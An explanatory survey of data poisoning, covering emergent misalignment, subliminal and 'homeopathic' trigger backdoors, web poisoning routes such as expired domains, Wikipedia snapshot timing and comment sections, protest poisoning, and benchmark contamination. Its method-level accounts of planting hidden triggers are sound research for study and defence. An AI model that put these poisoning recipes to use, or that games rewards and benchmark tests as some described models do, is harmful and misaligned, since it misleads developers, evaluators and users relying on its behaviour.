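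Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers as well as the flaws. Later studies that they cite support the related idea that training on insecure code strengthens internal features that also drive other kinds of harmful behaviour.

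This has drawbacks as a method of attack. One of those studies found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure, which is far more than an outsider is likely to control. A customer who fine-tunes a model on a dataset from a single bad source is more exposed. The same study found that further training on a few benign examples greatly reduced the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is also uneven across test questions. Betley and colleagues also trained models that were misaligned only when a trigger was present, which ordinary tests would miss.

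### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a model can pick up a trait from data that would look harmless to a reviewer, unlike insecure code, whose flaws a careful reviewer could find. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any response that was not a plain list and trained a student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such shift.

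Misalignment spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and used it as the teacher. They also removed any of its lists that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8%, even though the researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless.

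The teacher and student must start from the same model, or from closely matched ones. Traits did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, or between most pairs of OpenAI models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. The failures between different models are strong evidence against a hidden reference to owls in the numbers, because any capable model should learn from such a reference.

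Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the condition. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same parameters and that training moves the teacher's parameters by a small step $\Delta_T$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives that shows how the outputs on some input depend on the parameters, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta_T$. With squared error as the loss and $\eta$ as the learning rate, a student that imitates these outputs takes the step

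$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step almost always points partly in the same direction as the teacher's, and never against it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different parameters, its $J$ is different and the product can be negative. The theorem covers only one small step, so it does not predict how much of a trait will pass to the student in real training.

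Outsiders can meet the condition by downloading an open-weight model and using it as a teacher for other copies of it. Companies also routinely train new models on the outputs of earlier versions, so they could pass on a trait by accident.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the model's parameters. Later tests with full fine-tuning are evidence against this explanation, though most of the student models in those tests lost the trait as training continued.

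### Homeopathic learning

Clean data usually weakens subliminal learning. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that transmission nearly stopped when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found conditions under which clean data strengthens subliminal learning.

One experiment told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. The poison was 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. The clean data came from the original model, which continued similar lists for users with other names or no name. A student model trained only on the poison never answered ordinary questions in German. A student trained on the poison and 100,000 clean lists answered in German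 72% of the time when the question included the name, and never otherwise.

Longer training does not explain this. A student that trained on the 5,000 poison samples for as many steps as the mixture required still gave no German answers. Nor did a larger dose help much: 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced at most 4%. When the training set always had 30,000 lists, the rate was zero with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison and zero again with 100% poison. (A second set of runs reached only 36.7% at the same mixture, so the height of the peak is uncertain.)

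Clarke and colleagues then looked for the effect in settings that did not involve subliminal learning:

- **Bird names.** The poison was 600 requests for a bird species, each with the trigger name and an answer that has been obsolete since the 19th century. The clean data used other names and bird names from the same old book that people still use.
- **Reward hacking.** The poison showed an assistant gaming the criterion by which its work would be graded, under a system prompt that asked for this. Developers use such prompts, called inoculation prompts, so that a model will link bad behaviour to the request and behave well without it. The clean data showed normal answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt.
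- **Digits.** The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The clean data was 9,000 images of the same digits without that patch and with correct labels. All the classifiers also saw correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, and the test was whether the patch would turn these into 7s.

| Trait | Poison only | With clean data | With clean data, no trigger |
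|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The digit result is the cleanest because every run had the same number of training steps, and adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the error rate to 6.2%. The bird result is probably overstated, because an AI judge decided which answers showed the persona. A person checked 220 answers that the judge had accepted from a related set of runs and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them.

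The reward-hacking effect is the smallest and the most worrying. Every training set had 970 examples, and the student with 194 poison samples became more misaligned than the one trained only on poison. The untrained model's misalignment rate was 4.3%, while the rate for the student with 194 poison samples was 9.5% under a prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt.

The clean data had to resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, there were no German answers. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instructions raised misalignment only to 9.7%, and mathematics problems did not raise it. The trigger was also necessary. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

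### Why contrast moves the trait onto the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned list has two features, the number task and the trigger name, and they always occur together. The student could therefore credit the German tendency to either. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{name}}$ be the shares of the tendency that it credits to each. With $n_p$ poison samples and $n_c$ clean ones, training minimises

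$$n_p\,(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{name}})^2 \;+\; q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 \;+\; a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 \;+\; c\,b_{\text{name}}^2$$

The first term is the error on the poison. The second is the error on the clean lists, which contain the task but no German tendency. $q$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely these lists match the poisoned task. The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $c$ is much larger than $a$. A network represents a whole task more strongly than one name, so a smaller change to the parameters is enough to attach German to the task.

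Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$n_p\,(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{name}}) = (a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{name}}$$

and therefore

$$b_{\text{name}} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

An ordinary question may contain the name but does not ask for a list of numbers, so only $b_{\text{name}}$ affects the answer. The table uses the researchers' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, with perfectly matched clean data.

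| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Credited to the task | Credited to the name | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 95.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 96.7% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 18.6% | 62.6% | 18.8% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1.1% | 76.0% | 22.8% |

Without clean data, the student learns almost the whole tendency but attaches it to making number lists, where it does not show. Adding more poison does not change this. Each clean list weakens the link between the task and the tendency, so the student can fit the poison only by attaching the tendency to the name. Unrelated clean data ($q = 0$) does not change the first row. The share attached to the name cannot exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, however much clean data there is, so the attack needs a minimum number of poison samples. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poison samples with 100,000 clean lists.

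Measurements inside the students are consistent with this account. Clarke and colleagues first measured how far an instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's internal activity, and got 736 in their units. In a student trained only on poison, activity had shifted slightly in the same direction, by 100 with the name present and 51 without it. In a student trained on the mixture, it had shifted by 600 with the name and only about 30 without it.

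The regression does not explain all the results. It implies that poison alone never works, but 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data made Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, answer in German 76% of the time on average at the point in training when the effect was strongest. It also predicts that the most effective mixture is half poison when the clean data match perfectly, but the bird-name effect peaked at 15% poison or less. Finally, too much clean data weakened the effect of 500 poison samples once most training batches contained no poison.

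Clean examples that contain the trigger instead weaken the unwanted behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) replaced up to half of the bad answers under an inoculation prompt with good ones, and the unwanted trait weakened roughly in proportion to the share replaced. A developer can do this with its own prompt, but not with an attacker's trigger that it does not know.

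### Judging a dataset in isolation

A cautious developer might test a batch of outside data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone. The 5,000 number lists would pass this test. They contain no German, and the model trained on them behaves normally even when a question includes the trigger. The backdoor appears only when the developer adds the batch to its own clean data, which would also pass if tested alone. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest a similar problem across separate stages of training, since an amount of poisoned data that looks harmless at one stage can have an effect when the model has also been poisoned at another.

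A safer test would train on the full mixture, from the same starting model and through all the later stages, but it takes much more computation and the tester still has to guess the trigger. If one supplier's examples share a template, tag or topic that the others lack, that feature could serve as a trigger, so the developer can test prompts that contain it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data, but they have not tried this. Doing so would be hardest when a developer combines the outputs of several specialised models, because the distinguishing feature could be the subject itself, such as medicine or law.

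Homeopathic learning may be rare in practice. The experiments used two small language models and a digit classifier, with poison that the researchers constructed, and did not cover pretraining. The effect also did not appear with one dataset, of risky financial advice, which made the model misaligned on its own. In that case, 1,500 poison samples without a trigger made 19% to 25% of answers misaligned, and adding 30,000 ordinary examples brought the rate back to about that of the original model. But when the poison included a trigger, the same dilution left about half of the answers misaligned when the trigger was present, and almost none otherwise.

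## Evidence from the open web and from reported incidents

Most of the experiments so far began with the poison already in the training data, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get it there. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much of the web's text and images an outsider could tamper with before a developer collects it. Reports of real attacks are harder to judge, because a chatbot's false answer may come from a web page it has just looked up rather than poisoned training data.

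### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million images, pairs each address with a caption, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. If the owner of one of those sites lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because later users get different images from the ones the dataset's compilers saw.

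"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that $60 a year would buy enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But on the day COYO-700M came out, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were for sale for less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, which gave the domains of the first sites they collected time to expire.

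The attack affects only people who download the images after an attacker buys the expired domains. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An attacker who buys domains can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list, but can choose domains whose images already have useful captions. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-style model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make an image generator's safety filter reject a harmless picture succeeded more than 90% of the time.

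After the team warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began including file hashes, which reveal whether an image has changed. The team also built an optional check into the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies, or snapshots, twice a month. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The program works through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

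They combined this timing error with how quickly edits were reverted over 18 months of Wikipedia's history, and estimated that about 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English edition would end up in a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would stop anyone from reaching these rates across a whole encyclopedia. An attacker targeting one article could still try again at every snapshot. The researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until moderators had reviewed recent edits. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

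Wikipedia is also a small part of a language model's pretraining data. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Poisoning 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect about 0.004% of all documents in the dataset. The effect on a model could be larger than this share suggests, because developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training.

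### Comments on other people's pages

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measures a route with a wider reach, the comment sections of ordinary websites. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with short poison texts and ran the pages through the tools that had produced Dolma 3. The poison survived the extraction of plain text from the page 71.9% of the time. Of the pages that got that far, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the final dataset is therefore

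$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Software that posts comments automatically could do this. Advertisements don't work for planting text, because their content never appears in what the crawler saves.

The comparison with 250 documents understates the attacker's task if the total amount of poisoned text matters. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas these comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and more than six million attempts. However, an attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would succeed about 30 times as often per attempt. Nobody has tested either figure on live websites. The researchers posted comments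 only on private test sites, so they don't know how many would get past spam filters and moderators.

They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of new comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, these rates were 54.0% and 51.3%, and larger models generally kept less of the bias than smaller ones. By contrast, the biased comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' models survived post-training. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a further test, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

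### Tay and the Gmail filter

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of data poisoning and one of the least clear. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. They certainly fed Tay hostile text, but users had also discovered that Tay would repeat a message if asked, which requires no learning. Microsoft never published an account of how Tay learned from conversations, so outsiders can't tell which of the other messages, if any, came from a changed model.

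A less famous case is better evidence of deliberate poisoning because the system's operator reported it. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, then head of Google's anti-abuse research, described at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Spammers used accounts they controlled to falsely label huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", the same attack as on the toy filter but at full scale. Only Google could see the labels arriving, which is how it knew about the attacks. Bursztein called them "attempts" and did not say how much spam got through as a result.

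### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in many languages. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that a nonprofit called the American Sunlight Project had warned that the sites seemed meant for chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it named "LLM grooming".

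In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and avoided the question in the rest (infoDOCKET, 2025).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower figure. The study put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating each from two countries, and 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the disinformation. About 8% of answers, including some of those 21, linked to Pravda sites, mostly while disputing the claim or reporting it as unverified. The study criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it.

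They attribute the bad answers to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions, and none from questions about widely debunked stories. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

That last step is doubtful, because poisoned training data should also do the most harm on topics with little clean text, and a propagandist who floods the web might fill such voids on purpose. The narrowness of the questions therefore can't show which explanation is right. The links are better evidence, because the critics found no invented web addresses among them, and chatbots that cite real pages on obscure subjects have probably just looked them up. NewsGuard's wording also suggests retrieval, since Meduza (2025) quotes it as saying that the network was infiltrating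 the chatbots' "retrieved data". The two sides disagree more about how often chatbots repeat the stories than about where the chatbots find them.

*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post by Schneier, quotes a journalist who posted an invented article about tech reporters who excel at eating hot dogs, ranking himself first. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the experiment shows how fast search alone can spread a falsehood, since no developer retrains a large model on new web pages overnight.

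Pravda articles have nevertheless reached Common Crawl, a widely used source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports 37 pages from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release. DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from them, because the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cut-off of December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

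DFRLab gave a Meta model the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. This is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but not that RT had put it there to influence models, or that the model would endorse the claim if asked. In the same test, the model did not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab interprets this as a sign that Meta had filtered out these pages or not used them, but they may still have been in the training data, because models rarely memorise text that appears there only once or twice.

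Common Crawl missed much of a third campaign, run by Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms. It saved many of the pages without their articles, because the articles load through a script that the crawler doesn't run.

A chatbot's operator can block Pravda sites in its searches at any time, but developers have to remove them from the data before training. The developers of TildeOpen LLM excluded the network's domains and others under European Union sanctions, and they knew of no earlier model whose makers had taken such steps against Russian state propaganda. Filtering by domain misses claims that have spread to other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's sites cited on Wikipedia and in notes that users of the social network X attach to posts.

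### Nightshade, Poison Fountain and a false death

Some people poison data openly, as a protest against AI companies. The most sophisticated tool they use is Nightshade, which a team at the University of Chicago released in January 2024 for artists who don't want image generators trained on their work. It works much like feature collision. Given a picture of a dog, the program generates a picture of an unrelated subject, such as a cat, then alters the dog picture slightly so that an image generator's network represents it much like the cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures learns to draw something cat-like when a user asks for a dog. In the developers' tests, training on fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a popular generator, drew for a prompt. A small number is enough because only a small share of a generator's training images shows any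 one subject, which leaves few clean images to counteract the altered ones. Outsiders can't tell whether Nightshade has changed any company's model, because they can't see how many altered images the company collected or whether it discarded them.

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, targets language models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that it offers website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to an endless supply of corrupted text, mainly computer code with logic errors. An insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. The project says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". No model is known to have been damaged.

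The 250-document result that the project's supporters often cite doesn't help their case much. Three academics at Monash University wrote in Stuff (2026) that 250 poisoned documents could compromise the outputs of models of any size, but Souly and colleagues' backdoor spoiled outputs only when the prompt contained a rare trigger. Code with ordinary bugs has no trigger and competes with all the correct code in the training data, so making a model write worse programs in general would probably require poisoning a substantial share of that data. Developers can also run code, or have another model check it, and throw out what fails.

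AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (August 2026) reported a more visible success. Members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers had posted that President Donald Trump died of rabies on June 7, and for a time the AI search summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the claim. The supposed death was only weeks old and the summary later stopped mentioning it, as one would expect if the tool had been summarising Reddit posts found by its search. AdNews says that the model "absorbed" the claim, but nothing in its report suggests that anyone had trained a model on the posts. Reddit has not acted against the group because it considers the posts "clearly satire". One post gave Vice President JD Vance's age at death as 205, which a human reader would take as a sign of satire.

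### The argument over protest poisoning

The Monash academics defend data poisoning as a possible form of civil disobedience. They compare it to the Montgomery bus boycott and to hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. They argue that breaking the law to resist may be just if companies violate people's privacy, take creative work and destroy jobs with the state's approval. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who held that civil disobedience can stabilise a constitutional system. Thomson, an Australian lecturer in visual communication, sees poisoning by artists as a response to an intrusion on their moral rights, though technology companies would see it only as a fault to repair. Poison Fountain's insider argues instead that AI threatens humanity and that "What's left is weapons", because the technology has already spread and regulation has come too late.

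Critics mainly object that poisoning may harm bystanders. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large companies filter their data heavily, while models for hospitals and banks often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks, so poisoning may hurt the wrong people. It adds that spreading more false information worsens a problem that critics of AI already complain about. The Monash academics concede much of this, since users trust AI systems too readily and may act on corrupted answers. They also say that poisoners may be breaking British or American computer-misuse laws. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, says such tricks can show how easily AI systems go wrong, but finds it hard to see them as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content.

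The comparison with civil disobedience is weaker than the Monash article suggests. Rawls meant public acts by people willing to accept the legal consequences, but poison works best when nobody knows where it is. The objection about bystanders also applies much less to Nightshade than to the others. An artist who alters their own pictures affects only models whose developers take them, and human viewers still see the picture, whereas a false report of a death misleads anyone who reads it.

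### What companies fear

In 2020, Microsoft researchers surveyed 28 organisations, which ranked data poisoning as their greatest worry about machine learning. One financial company said it feared an attack like the one on Tay. The ranking may therefore reflect a single famous incident more than the organisations' own experience. Of the 28 organisations, 25 also said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems.

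Later surveys suggest many more attacks than the handful that are public. In 2025 the British compliance company IO questioned about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States, and 26% said that their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the previous year. Some companies may have kept real attacks quiet. But the figure is better evidence of concern than of attacks, because respondents may also have counted mislabelled data, prompt injection or false documents in a company's search index, and a manager can hardly confirm poisoning without tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples.

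### The missing incidents

Carlini (2023) said in a talk on the domain and Wikipedia attacks, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, that there were about 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning but almost no "real" attacks. One reason, Carlini said, was that researchers tend to study how much harm an attack could do rather than whether anyone could carry it out.

The team had looked for real cases in a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the originals, searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain, and its new owner was showing advertisements. A similar search of LAION-400M found changed images on more than four million domains. The team checked a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious. This is evidence that the attack was rare, but it covers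 only two datasets and one method. The LAION-400M search compared only the general appearance of the images, so it could have missed slight alterations like those used in clean-label poisoning.

Attackers have good reasons to leave training data alone. Someone who poisons the web has to wait months for a new model, can't be sure that the poison survived the filters, and may never find out whether it worked. Seeding search results takes a day, and the attacker can see the outcome by asking a chatbot. Gmail's spam filter was easier to poison than a language model is, partly because spammers could check their results by sending themselves test messages.

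There are equally good reasons why successful attacks would stay hidden. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Companies rarely publish their training data, and one that discovered poison might prefer not to announce it. Anand (2026) notes in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that a few hundred bad files are easy to miss in such large and varied collections. Even when users notice a planted falsehood, it looks like an ordinary chatbot mistake.

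A simple calculation shows how little the silence can settle. If there have been $N$ successful attacks and each has an independent chance $d$ of becoming public, the probability that none has is

$$(1-d)^N$$

If there were 100 attacks, each with a 1% chance of discovery, the probability of hearing about none of them would be 37%. If there were a single attack with a 50% chance of discovery, it would be 50%. Hearing of no attacks therefore gives an observer almost no reason to prefer one of these possibilities to the other. It is evidence against there having been 100 attacks that each had a 50% chance of discovery, because the probability of hearing about none of them would be less than one in a million trillion trillion.

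So the lack of reported incidents is better evidence about some attacks than others. Poison that made a popular model much worse at everything, or made it repeat a false claim to everyone who asked, would be hard to overlook, so such attacks have probably been rare or unsuccessful. But a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows could be in a widely used model today without anyone having reason to suspect it.

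## Corrupted test data and benchmarks

People who corrupt a test can often see the effect on a public leaderboard, unlike people who poison the web. Corrupting a test doesn't change the model, but it misleads the model's buyers and may lead its developer to release it with too few safeguards.

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, usually with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. A score can be misleading if test questions accidentally leaked into the training data, the developer deliberately trained on them, the answer key is wrong, or someone manipulated the judging.

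Small distortions matter because leading models score so close together. On a 500-question test, a model that scores 80% gets 400 questions right, and one that scores 82% gets 410. If the weaker model had trained on ten of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, the two would tie. If the leaked questions were random, it would take about 50 to produce a tie, because the model would have got 40 of those right anyway. Changing the answer key for just five questions would also produce a tie, if each change replaced the stronger model's right answer with the weaker model's wrong one. Both models would then score 405.

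A gap of ten answers could also arise by chance. If the questions are a random sample of those that could have been on the test, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat less if both models tend to get the same questions wrong.

### Accidental leaks

Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, can happen without an attacker. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, lists three routes: web pages that quote the questions, synthetic data based on them, and public datasets that include test sets. The developers searched their training data for text from 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 on which they reported results. Even in the worst-affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents matched. But the search relied on shared runs of words, so it missed paraphrases and translations.

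Reworded copies of test questions may be common in training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) estimates that for each question in MBPP, a programming benchmark, about 4 in 10,000 training examples mean the same thing. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on data that contained reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at that rate. The models' scores also rose on MuSR questions that the added data did not cover.

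Exact copies had a narrower effect in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), which pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. These small models had memorised the text, whereas the larger ones seem to have learned how MuSR questions work, and neither kind of gain is strong evidence of a model's wider abilities.

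### Training on the test

Training on a test deliberately leaves much the same traces as training on it by accident. The most suggestive evidence of intent is a large difference between developers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had little or no post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer.

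The table shows the share of leaked questions in tests of programming (HumanEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and science (OpenBookQA). The last two columns show average scores over 20 benchmarks, before and after counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
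| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is probably too harsh, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them beforehand.

ERNIE reproduced a typing error from one HumanEval problem. It also recited questions in order, which suggests that the training data included the test files themselves, not only scattered quotations. That doesn't prove intent, because Baidu could have used a dataset without knowing that it contained the test files. ERNIE also recited nothing from some other benchmarks, which would be a little surprising if Baidu was trying to cheat.

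Kimi K3.1 Pro, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows similar signs. The benchmark Terminal-Bench gives agents computer tasks and checks the results with tests they cannot see. One task asks for a harmonisation in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges, but Kimi listed the ranges the hidden tests allow for all four voices. While solving tasks normally, it stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An expert might guess some of these rules, since choirs have conventional ranges. But a study by Schaeffer and Räuker, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicated, found that Kimi kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it.

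### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and discarding the faulty ones. Developers then used it widely to announce progress.

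In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). A model could write a correct fix and still fail, because the tests in 35.5% of the audited tasks required details that the description did not mention, such as a function with a particular name, and the tests in another 18.8% checked for features that the description left out.

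The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks, but 82 faulty tasks are already 16.4% of the whole benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the independent research group Epoch AI, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no model could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, but the model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly when the project had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used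 another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much remembering fixes raises models' scores. They disguised the projects by rewording the descriptions and by renaming, reordering and rewriting parts of the code without changing what it did. Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, so it had not simply made the work harder.

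Bad fixes can also pass the tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

Most of this looks accidental. The tests are too strict because programmers wrote them to check one change, not to grade other people's solutions. Models have memorised the fixes because the projects are public and popular. Models from three competing companies did so, which fits shared exposure better than three separate decisions to cheat. But the evidence would look the same if a developer had trained on the fixes deliberately, or had noticed them in the data and left them there. The tests were also open to attack in principle, because they come from contributions to public projects, and a contributor could have written tests that favoured the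 way one model tends to write code. Nothing in OpenAI's audit suggests that anyone did.

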